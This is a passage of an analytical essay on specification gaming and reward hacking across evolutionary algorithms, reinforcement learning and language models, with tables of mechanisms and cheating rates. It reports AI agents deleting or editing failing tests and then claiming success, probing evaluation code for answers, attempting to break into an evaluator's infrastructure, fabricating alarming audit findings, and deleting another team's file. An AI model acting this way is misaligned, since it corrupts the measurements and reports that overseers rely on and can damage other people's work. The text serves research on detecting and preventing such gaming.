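Leaked answers and tests that a candidate recognises as tests need a separate category, and one category, information leaks, covers both. In a leak, the candidate scores well by using information about the answer or the test that the evaluation should not have made available. The other mechanisms arise between a candidate's behaviour and its score, whereas a leak passes information from the evaluation to the candidate.

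The repairs confirm that this is a separate fault, because they change what the candidate can observe and leave the scoring rule alone. Ellefsen and colleagues shuffled the food and poison, Ofria randomised the test inputs, and evaluators can remove later changes from a copy of a project. Protection against tampering doesn't change what the candidate can observe. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found several models editing the test files, which never worked because the scoring system restores those files before grading. However, restoring a file doesn't stop an agent from using an answer it has already read there.

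Whether something counts as a leak depends on the purpose of the evaluation, even more than it does for other kinds of gaming. Reading documentation online is normal work for a programmer, and reading a published fix would be too if the aim were only to get the software working. Hamin and Edelman therefore recommend that each benchmark have standard rules about what agents may use. Without them, laboratories may disagree about whether the same behavior is a success or cheating.

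Faulty checkers don't need a sixth category, since errors in the evaluator's code can count as bugs. A single incident may combine several mechanisms. The OpenAI agents that tampered with evaluation settings also exploited an information leak when they retrieved private grading code, even though they had to break in to get it. Restoring the settings would have undone the tampering, but the agents would still have known how the grading worked.

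## Which mechanisms have appeared under which optimizers

The table below shows which optimizers have produced which kinds of gaming. "Unplanned" means that the behaviour arose in a system that nobody had built to allow it or test for it. "Built" means that it has appeared only where researchers deliberately created the opportunity. "None" means that there is no clear case. These grades don't measure how often a behaviour occurs.

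| Mechanism | Evolutionary algorithms | Classical reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug exploit | Unplanned: swimmers powered by time-step errors | Unplanned: hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes | Unplanned: programs that quit before their tests had run |
| Objective loophole | Unplanned: tall creatures that fell over | Unplanned: the boat that circled for points | Unplanned: a server flooded with data instead of trapped in a loop |
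| Measurement tampering | Unplanned: deleted answer files | Built: agents that moved the blocks showing their reward | Unplanned: o3's changes to how a test measured time |
| Rater exploitation | Built, with a machine judge: the striped "school bus". None with people | Unplanned: the hand in front of the camera | Unplanned: persuasive arguments for wrong answers |

This section groups cases by the optimizer that produced them, regardless of the task. The controller that made fireballs vanish from a learned simulator is therefore listed under evolution, although its task was a standard one for reinforcement learning.

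The last two columns overlap because developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming after such training than before it. "Classical" here means a policy that starts untrained and learns only from its task. The two columns differ mainly in what the candidate had learned beforehand and what it can act on.

### The disputed grades

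Much of the evidence about language models comes from settings designed to catch them cheating. ImpossibleBench used tasks that could not be passed honestly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming tasks in which they could hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files, and saw explicit cheating from the commercial coding agents OpenAI Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. If this were the only evidence, the loophole cell would read only "built". But language models have also exploited loopholes in benchmarks designed for other purposes. GPT-4o flooded its server in a benchmark meant to measure hacking skill, and CAISI found code written for particular tests in old records from an ordinary software benchmark.

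Language models have also tampered with measurements outside benchmarks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, an agent asked to convert a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then said it had converted them. Other agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and quietly did it anyway. Developers use tests to find out whether code works, so these agents had altered that measurement.

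The weakest "unplanned" grade is the one for bug exploits by language models. It rests on the OpenAI training run that Baker and colleagues described. One trick in that run was to make the submitted program quit early, and the test system still gave it credit. This looks like a bug in the evaluator, because the program changed no tests or files and the repair is to treat a missing result as a failure. Someone could reasonably call it tampering, since the program did cut the tests short. If it were classified that way, the grade would have to rest on systems such as AlphaEvolve, which are only partly language models.

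The rater made the mistake in the robot hand case, so "built" remains the better grade for tampering under classical reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues would count the case as tampering, which would change two cells by moving it up a row and giving classical reinforcement learning an unplanned case there.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune set an evolutionary search to maximize a network's confidence in order to see what it would produce. The striped pattern therefore shows that evolution can exploit a learned rater, but it is hardly an example of evolution doing so by accident.

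### What candidates can reach

In both cells graded "built", the candidates normally can't affect the relevant part of the scoring process. A policy playing an Atari game chooses among at most 18 joystick actions at each step, and code outside the game turns the result into a reward. No series of joystick actions can edit that code unless it exploits a bug like the one that lets Super Mario players run arbitrary code.

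Most evolved robots have no scoring code to alter in their simulated worlds. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, observes that these worlds usually contain little more than walls and the objects the task requires, because anything else takes effort to model and computing time to run. Lehman worries that robots in such worlds can't learn to avoid side effects, since they have nothing of value to break.

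Whether tampering is possible depends on what the optimizer can access, and the best evidence for this comes from comparing cases under the same kind of optimizer. Evolutionary algorithms have produced many creatures that exploited physics bugs and badly chosen formulas, but the clear case of tampering comes from GenProg, whose programs could delete files. Reinforcement learning agents in ordinary games have not tampered with their rewards, but they usually did when DeepMind's REALab represented the reward as blocks they could push. Language models edited the tests in ImpossibleBench only when the test files were writable.

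Reach also explains the other sparse cell, evolved candidates that mislead human raters, because a candidate can mislead a rater only if a rater judges it. People judge answers when developers train language models on preferences, and they judged clips of the grasping robot, but evolutionary algorithms normally score candidates with a formula. People do judge candidates in interactive evolution, but they tire quickly.

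Lehman proposes using interactive evolution more, so that the people breeding the robots can reject those that cause damage. Many people, or a model of their choices, would share the work. This might well make the robots safer, but the longer searches could also produce the missing case.

Reach isn't always fixed in advance, because for some agents it depends partly on skill. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a set-up mistake made one of AISI's cybersecurity tests impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

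### Trials, gradients and prior knowledge

A rival explanation is that the optimizers themselves differ. They make different numbers of attempts and learn from them in different ways, and only language models start with information about what a test file is. On this view, classical reinforcement learning might rarely tamper even if it had access.

The number of attempts matters most when an exploit takes several steps. Suppose a trick needs five particular joystick actions in a row, and the policy picks among 18 actions at random. It will succeed once in

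18⁵ ≈ 1.9 million attempts.

If a program can delete a file with a single instruction, one mutation is enough to produce that exploit. GenProg found its exploit while normally trying no more than 400 programs, so the number of mutations an exploit requires seems to matter at least as much as the number of programs tried.

Gradients add a second difficulty. Reinforcement learning usually changes a policy a little at a time, in the direction that raises its average reward. Suppose a policy tampers with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ) and otherwise plays honestly, and that training adjusts the number θ. The average reward is

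J = p × (reward for tampering) + (1 − p) × (honest reward),

and the slope of J, which determines the size of an average training step, is

p(1 − p) × (reward for tampering − honest reward).

If p, the probability that the policy tampers, is one in a million and tampering earns 300 points more than honest play, the slope is about 0.0003. For two equally likely honest actions whose rewards differ by one point, the slope is 0.25, more than 800 times as steep. On average, training therefore pushes the policy towards small improvements in what it already does much more strongly than towards a large reward it rarely gets. If the policy does tamper, that one attempt can cause a large update, so gradients delay the discovery but do not prevent it. An evolutionary algorithm has less trouble with rare successes because it can copy a lucky variant whole as soon as it appears.

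Prior knowledge changes how likely a system is to game its objective before any trial and error. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that older systems found exploits through random exploration, while recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them and then exploit the objective deliberately. Experiments with teams of agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) support this. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work.

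An agent's abilities also affect how it games a reward that stays the same. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) used four reinforcement learning environments with faulty rewards, and varied the agent's network size, how finely it could set its actions, and the noise in its observations. More capable agents typically earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward fell sharply past a certain level of capability. Access to the scoring code didn't change, so it can't explain these differences. But the faults were in the rewards themselves, so the result may not carry over to tampering.

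In finished language models, however, AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempts to cheat. AISI suggests that the details of training, including alignment training, shape the behaviour. The two findings are compatible because the 2022 experiments left faulty rewards in place and varied the agents, whereas companies that build more capable models also change how they train them, and may train them not to cheat.

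On present evidence, what an optimizer can access explains the empty cells better than its prior knowledge does, because ordinary reinforcement learning tampered once it had access, even without prior knowledge. Prior knowledge better explains how elaborate the gaming becomes. GenProg's programs and today's coding agents can both delete files, but only the agents have written code on an outside server to break into an evaluation.

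A fairer comparison would give the same programming task and the same number of scored attempts to three optimizers: one that mutates programs at random, one that trains a policy from scratch, and one that trains a language model. The answer file would be writable in half of the runs and inaccessible in the rest. If access matters most, all three should tamper with the file when they can. If prior knowledge matters more, only the language model should tamper within a small number of attempts. Training a copy of the same language model with an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients, would show whether gradients have a separate effect.

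An easier test would use REALab. Even agents with secure rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes there, so random exploration must have found them easily. Researchers could put the blocks at the end of a longer route, train some agents by reinforcement learning and others by evolution, and see which still tampered with them. If only the evolved agents did, the search method would matter more than this section suggests.

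### Hybrid systems

AlphaEvolve belongs in more than one column because a language model writes the changes to its programs and evolutionary selection chooses among the resulting programs. Bäuerle and colleagues say that one experiment can run for several days and generate tens of thousands of programs.

The language model may have used learned information about how evaluation functions work to write the program that redefined the length of its own list, or it may have written the program by accident and selection then kept it. The program's score would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

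The clustered polygons have a third possible cause. The numerical search inside an evolved program could have pushed the vertices together without any contribution from the language model or selection.

The table changes depending on which column the hybrids go in. AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable language models that were acting as judges, which nobody had planned. If this counts as evolution, the rater cell in that column rises from "built" to "unplanned". If the polygons count as the work of a language model, the doubtful grade for bug exploits in the language model column becomes firmer. Entering each case in both columns would be worse, because one event would look like two optimizers finding the same exploit independently. It is better to leave hybrids out of the table until someone has found out which part was responsible.

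The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents hacked the score more often when they could see the scoring functions. Selection uses only the scores, so it works the same way whether or not the agents can read the code behind them. This suggests that the language model caused the increase. A fuller test would run the system in four versions, combining each source of changes (a language model or random edits) with each way of choosing parents (by score or at random). If an exploit appears at the same rate when parents are chosen at random, it doesn't need selection.

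Hybrids also make it hard to count cases, because language models copy what they see. Vaid ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six models. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid's agents were teammates and weren't bred by an algorithm, but many hybrids, including the AI CUDA Engineer, show the language model earlier programs that scored well. Selection can then spread a cheat by keeping the program that contains it, and the language model can spread it by imitating that program when writing new ones. Rejecting the program doesn't fully solve the problem if the model has already seen it.

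A hundred cheating programs in one archive may thus go back to a single discovery. Statisticians have a rough formula for how much information related observations carry:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Fifty programs with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about 8.5. Nobody has measured ρ for AlphaEvolve or the AI CUDA Engineer, but given how readily agents copy, it would be unwise to assume that it is small.

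### Current rates of cheating

The table could in principle hold frequencies instead of grades, and two prominent sets of figures now exist for language models. The newer is from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan made public at the beginning of December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

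*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, so the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact position among the better models is uncertain. However, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

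A model's average cheating rate across scenarios doesn't show what kind of cheating it does. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in all of them. If that one scenario has an editable scorer, the first model has a serious tampering problem that its score doesn't reveal.

The scenarios also test different things, including, as Faisal describes them, tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Lehman would call this a negative side effect and not reward hacking, because the agent did free the space. Under the repair test it is an objective loophole, because the task didn't rule out deleting files in use. It isn't tampering,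 but it counts towards the same percentage. The tracker has a separate benchmark for flattery, so the cheating score misses much of what belongs under rater exploitation.

The other figures are from the AISI study, which covered five models on cybersecurity tasks. In these tasks a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system, within stated limits. Another language model read through the records and flagged runs in which the model went outside the limits or broke a rule. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, each from 475 runs:

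| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The highest and lowest rates correspond to about 67 and 37 runs. If the runs were independent, the 6.3 percentage point difference between these rates would have a standard error of about 2 points, so it is probably real. The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is only about six runs and could easily be chance.

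AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. The common attempts were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Searching for solutions and probing the software are attempts to obtain leaked information, and attacking the wrong system doesn't necessarily alter a measurement. The 14.1% rate could therefore include very little tampering or a fair amount.

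GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% in July and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in December also aren't comparable, so they don't show that OpenAI had nearly eliminated cheating. AISI counted attempts to cheat on tasks that require breaking into computers, while Gray Swan used everyday tasks and defined cheating differently.

To fill a cell properly, a test would have to count one mechanism at a time and divide by the number of runs in which that mechanism was possible. Suppose the scorer is editable in 20 of 100 runs, and the model tampers with it in 5 of those 20. The pooled rate is 5%, but the model tampers in 25% of the runs where it can. A developer deciding whether to give an agent write access needs the 25% figure.

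Data from real use can show how often a behavior occurs, but the categories reported may not correspond to mechanisms. Zhang found severe cases of overselling success in about 2% of the 8,600 coding sessions, and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. These categories describe how an agent misled someone or avoided scrutiny. Overselling could therefore involve either deleting a failing test or running the tests honestly and misreporting the results.

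Collections of anecdotes can't show how often agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, labeling 45 (1.2%) as test tampering and 622 (17.2%) as destructive actions. These percentages are shares of the reports, and nobody knows how many sessions produced no report.

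Even the ranking of mechanisms by number of reports may be wrong. People tend to notice a missing database, but they may not notice an edited test while the program seems to work. Suppose agents tamper with tests in 1,000 sessions and delete something important in 100. If users notice and report 1% of the tampering but half of the deletions, the collection will contain 10 reports of tampering and 50 of deletions, although tampering was ten times as common.

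The older collections select cases differently. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), which announced a well-known master list, explains that the list drew on earlier lists and readers' submissions, and was meant for clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. Lehman says that almost everyone who works with evolutionary algorithms has seen a fitness function go wrong, and that the number of funny stories was a main reason for collecting them. That effort may partly explain why the evolution column is full. If the lack of an unplanned tampering case in classical reinforcement learning rested only on such lists, it would be weak evidence, because a dull or ambiguous case might never have reached them.

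## Whether any one mechanism recurs under all three

A simple argument implies that gaming should appear under every optimizer, but even a sound version of it wouldn't show that any particular mechanism recurs. An optimizer favours candidates with high scores. Some of the candidates it can reach score well without doing what the designers wanted, and a long enough search will find one of these. Each of these steps depends on conditions. If they all hold, the differences between evolution, reinforcement learning and language models affect only how soon gaming appears.

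### Favouring high scores

Evolution copies whole candidates, while reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of actions, so it isn't obvious that they favour high scores in the same sense. The replicator equation, from evolutionary theory, allows a comparison. If x is the share of a population that uses some strategy, that share grows at the rate

x × (the strategy's score − the average score).

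Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that a simple reinforcement learning rule follows this same equation when its steps become very small. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out their result, and *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) treats natural selection and reinforcement learning as feedback loops with similar equations.

When every strategy's score is fixed, the equation has an exact solution. After time t, each share is proportional to

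starting share × e^(score × t).

Shapira and colleagues used this formula for flattery, with β in place of t. If 30% of a population had a one-point advantage, their share would reach 54% at t = 1, as agreement did in the flattery example when β was 1.

Ordinary gradient training is less similar. For a policy that tampers with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), the slope of the average reward contains the factor p(1 − p), and turning a change in θ into a change in p brings in the same factor again. The probability of tampering therefore grows at a rate proportional to

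p²(1 − p)² × (reward for tampering − honest reward),

whereas the replicator equation has p(1 − p) only once. If p is one in a million, the gradient rule is about a million times slower. Both procedures favour the exploit, but evolution is much better at spreading a rare one.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. Lee Altenberg applied it to genetic algorithms in 1995, and the new paper applies it to language models. Leaving mutation aside, the change in how common a trait is equals

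covariance of score and trait / average score.

Suppose 10% of candidates exploit a fault and score 3, while the rest score 1. The average score is 1.2, and the covariance between score and exploiting the fault is 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.18. The share of candidates that exploit the fault therefore rises by 0.18 / 1.2 = 0.15, to 25% in the next generation. If no candidate exploits the fault, the covariance is zero however high the exploit would score, so selection can't spread the exploit until something else produces it.

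The equation also applies to traits that the reward doesn't target. *Trait Hitchhiking* is about such traits, which become more common because they accompany something that is rewarded. A habit can therefore spread during training without raising the score, so calling it gaming requires evidence that it raised the score.

None of this applies when a trained language model games a task, because no selection takes place during the task. If the model pursues a high score, it does so because of a tendency it learned in training or because of how it represents the task.

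### Whether exploits are within reach

Wang and colleagues give a general reason to expect that some bad candidates will have good scores. In their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, designers care about many things at once, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but the optimizer receives a single number, so very different behaviours must get the same score. For example, with five ordinary tests and one for the bug, GenProg's formula has only 12 possible values, so countless different programs must share each one.

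But a shared score can be harmless, as when two correct programs that work in different ways both get 15 points. The counting also doesn't show that a bad candidate with a top score is close enough for the search to reach. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable proxies has the same limit. Some checks leave almost nothing to exploit. When Dupont and colleagues recalculated their matrix multiplication result in exact fractions, a false result could have passed only through an error in the checker.

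*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) shows how much depends on the scoring. Rosu and Wang trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. One reward rose with how concerning the findings looked, and another gave a simple pass or fail on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor gamed both, by making up alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and mixed in models with nothing to find. The auditor's score for audit quality rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of the much larger Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. The optimizer was still reinforcement learning, but its earlier exploits no longer earned high rewards, though longer training might find subtler ones.

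Reach also differs between mechanisms, so the argument predicts at most that each optimizer will game its score somehow.

### How long a search takes

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is a winning exploit, and that the search picks candidates at random. The chance of meeting at least one exploit in n trials is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ,

which is about 1% after 100 trials, 63% after 10,000 and over 99.99% after 100,000.

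GenProg normally tried at most 400 programs, which gives a chance of about 4% of finding such an exploit. Fifty projects of that size would try 20,000 programs between them and have an 86% chance of finding at least one. Lehman and colleagues requested anecdotes from a whole field and chose 32 of the 90 submissions, so exploits that are very rare in any one project had a good chance of being included.

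Real searches are guided by the score, which can make an exploit easier or harder to find than it would be by random search. Suppose an exploit needs two changes, each with a 1 in 100 chance per trial. A random search has to make both at once, which takes 10,000 trials on average. If the first change raises the score a little on its own, selection keeps it and the search needs only about 200 trials. This probably happened with Sims's swimmers, since a slightly faster twitch gained slightly more false energy. But if the first change lowers the score, selection keeps removing it.

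Reinforcement learning can also stop looking. As a policy settles on what already works, it tries other things less often. Suppose the chance of trying the exploit is 1 in 10,000 during the first 1,000 trials and halves with every 1,000 after that. The expected number of times the policy ever tries it is

0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2,

and the chance that it tries it even once is only about 18%, however long training lasts. "Enough search" then never comes. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a related rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies that a model explores early determine what it goes on to learn.

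Chance also affects which exploits an optimizer finds. In a toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting the model choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The runs still ended very differently. In one, the model learned to announce that its draft was complete and deserved full marks, while in others it claimed to have feelings or adopted strange identities. The absence of an exploit from one run is therefore weak evidence that the optimizer couldn't have found it.

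Prior knowledge changes the initial probability of using an exploit. A program that mutates at random might delete an answer file once in 10,000 trials. If a language model with prior knowledge of answer files does it once in 10, it has a 90% chance of doing so within 22 trials. Vaid's agents were faster still, with 33% cheating in the first round. Knowledge can also make an exploit less likely, because a model that recognises it as cheating can decline to use it, which a random search cannot do.

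### Four versions of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen, so the law does not identify a single cause behind every case of gaming.

In the regressional variant, the score equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest-scoring answers also favors those with lucky errors. This happened in AlphaEvolve when cheap language models judged answers and occasionally accepted a bad one at random. In the extremal variant, the score matches the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. Punch's formula for carbon energies worked when the atoms were at normal distances but failed when they were on top of each other.

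In the causal variant, the score normally accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. A thermometer reads high in a warm room, but blowing warm air at the thermometer doesn't heat the room. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own aims exploits someone else's reliance on the measure. A language model that hides its cheating because a monitor will read its reasoning comes close to this.

These variants divide up the cases differently from the four mechanisms. Rater exploitation can take any of the forms. A judge's random errors are regressional, and the striped "school bus" is extremal because it lies far from any photograph in the network's training data. The reward model that favoured apologies fits the causal variant, since apologising doesn't make an answer better. A model that writes messages to sway its judge is at least close to the adversarial variant. The causal variant also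 spans more than one mechanism, since it covers both the deleted answer files and the boat that hit targets without finishing the race.

In every variant, someone relied on a connection between score and goal, and the search broke it. This is hardly more than the definition of specification gaming, so it can't explain why one case happens and another doesn't. The adversarial variant is more informative because it needs a candidate that represents the measure and acts on it, while the other three need only selection by score, which any optimizer supplies.

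### A weak and a strong standard

Whether a mechanism recurs depends on how much has to be the same. A weak standard requires only that the same part of the scoring process fails under all three optimizers, while a strong one also requires that the optimizers find the exploit in the same way.

| Mechanism | Weak standard | Strong standard |
|---|---|---|
| Bug exploit | Met, if programs that quit before their tests ran were exploiting a bug | Not met: the language model often wrote out its plan |
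| Objective loophole | Met | Met by evolution and classical reinforcement learning; unproven for language models |
| Measurement tampering | Met only if worlds built to allow tampering count | Not met |
| Rater exploitation | Met only if an evolved image that fooled a classifier counts | Possibly met |

Objective loopholes are the only mechanism that meets the weak standard without a disputed case. In the cases of the falling creatures, the circling boat and the flooded server, the evaluator computed the score correctly, but the objective left something out.

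The creatures and the boat also found their loopholes in much the same way. Each began with random variation, and the optimizer kept or strengthened whatever scored well. The language models in ImpossibleBench instead read a test and wrote code to fit it, usually within a few attempts. A loophole could still spread through a language model's training even if the model never read what it was scored on. If users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up because they enjoyed them, selection alone would make flattery more common, as the replicator equation describes. That may be part of what happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. But nobody has established that the model had no representation of users' approval, so the case doesn't settle whether selection alone was responsible.

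Rater exploitation meets the weak standard poorly but the strong one surprisingly well. The striped image, the hand in front of the camera and the persuasive arguments for wrong answers all came from repeatedly raising a judge's score, and none of those experiments required a candidate that planned to deceive. The resemblance is loose, though, because the language model had already learned how people argue, while the image search started with no information about buses.

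The grade for tampering could easily change. If someone found an ordinary game in which a trained policy altered its own reward, tampering would meet the weak standard but still fail the strong one.

### Blind deletion and reasoning about a grader

Tampering shows the difference between the standards most clearly. The GenProg program that deleted the answer files had no information about tests or scores. If the experimenters had moved the answers to another folder, it would have run the same instruction and gained nothing. A coding agent that doesn't find the tests where it expects them can look elsewhere.

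This suggests distinguishing the two by changing what a candidate believes about its scoring and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards.

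The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, because a capable model might recognise a test if the prompt stated the grader's wishes. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one coding style and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents had to cover both parties because a model that reads only about the grader may assume that users want the same thing. They described what each party preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the models had no such behaviour to imitate.

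The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader. In another test, the model had made a promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

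| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. The gaps between the two sets are therefore more informative than the individual percentages.

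Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training this model to game its tests therefore seems to have made it more reward-seeking, but gaming and reward-seeking can also occur separately. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the circling boat as an example of gaming without reward-seeking, since the boat's policy had no concept of a reward. A model seeks reward without gaming if it considers special-casing the tests, decides that a grader would probably notice, and does the honest work instead.

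*Confusion around the term reward hacking* says that nobody had yet observed a reward seeker. This needn't contradict the o3 results, because the essay means a model that cares about reward for its own sake, while Højmark and colleagues measure sensitivity to a grader's preferences. That sensitivity is a matter of degree and might serve some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could favour several motivations close to reward-seeking, with different risks.

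Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on one model, and the o3 results come from one training run, so neither is much evidence of how common the effect is.

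### Why reward-seeking would spread

A model that works out what its grader rewards can use that strategy in many tasks, whereas a trick such as circling in a lagoon works in only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a method that quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. The method predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

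The formula for fixed scores shows why. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 times more likely to use a trick that suits one environment than a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Each round of training multiplies the odds of whatever it rewards by e, or about 2.7. If ten rounds all use the same environment, the trick and the habit earn equal reward, so the trick stays 1,000 times more common. If each round uses a different environment with its own trick, the habit earns reward ten times and each trick only once. The habit then gains on any one trick by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100, and ends up about eight times as common.

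*Physics of RL* explores this trade-off in a more detailed toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. The boundary is almost a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity required by roughly the same factor. But a strategy with a starting probability of zero would never spread, for the same reason that a trait no individual has can't spread through a population.

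GenProg and o3 may differ partly because of the range of tasks each faced, which has little to do with evolution or gradients. GenProg repaired one program against one set of tests, so a general ability to recognise tests would have helped no more than a single lucky deletion. Most evolved creatures and game-playing policies also faced only one scoring rule, whereas language models train on huge numbers of tasks with different graders. An evolutionary algorithm that bred programs across equally varied tasks, and let them read the scoring code, might also come to favour programs that looked for that code. Ofria's digital organisms evolved a limited ability to recognise a test. They stopped copying themselves when given its inputs, but they responded to a fixed cue and would have missed any other test.

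### What language models have read

The case for recurrence also depends on the three optimizers having found their exploits independently. Sims's creatures and the CoastRunners boat did not learn from text, but today's language models have very probably been trained on descriptions of both, as well as of the deleted answer files and many later exploits. A model that edits its tests might have learned the idea from accounts of other systems, in which case its behaviour is weak evidence of what an optimizer would find unaided.

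There is good evidence that the documents a model is given affect how much it games its objective. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites an experiment in which training on documents about reward hacking made a model do more of it. The experiment measured flattery and cheating on set tasks, apparently not behaviour under a reward the model had trained on, so it concerns run-time gaming. Anthropic's 2025 study first gave its model documents about ways to cheat and then rewarded the cheating, so the two influences are hard to separate. The o3 experiment goes further in one respect, because its documents contained no examples of cheating, only claims about what graders like, and still changed how often the late version broke its promise from 9% to 87%.

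Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that a model which had read nothing would tamper with probability 0.9 if tampering recurs under every optimizer, and with probability 0.3 if it doesn't. Seeing the model tamper then triples the odds of recurrence. Now suppose that reading alone would also lead it to tamper 80% of the time. The probabilities become

1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 and 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86,

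and the odds rise by only 14%. The case has gone from useful evidence to almost none.

The objection has much less force against the weak standard. If editing a test raises the score, the flaw is in the recording channel, whatever the model has read. Reading also can't supply every detail. Rosu and Wang wrote their auditing rewards for their own experiment, so the auditor had to discover what would earn those rewards, even if it knew in general that alarming reports impress people.

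Evolution and classical reinforcement learning provide the cleanest comparison, because neither evolved candidates nor reinforcement learning agents start with any knowledge of earlier exploits. Both methods have exploited bugs and loopholes in the objective without anyone planning it, so the evidence that these mechanisms recur under two optimizers doesn't depend on language models.

To test the third, researchers could remove accounts of specification gaming from a language model's pretraining data, train the model on programming tasks with editable tests, and compare it with a copy pretrained on the unfiltered data. If both learned to edit the tests at a similar rate, those accounts would not explain the behavior. But the filtered data would still include accounts of students cheating in exams, and removing those too would leave the model with little information about people.

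### One cause or several

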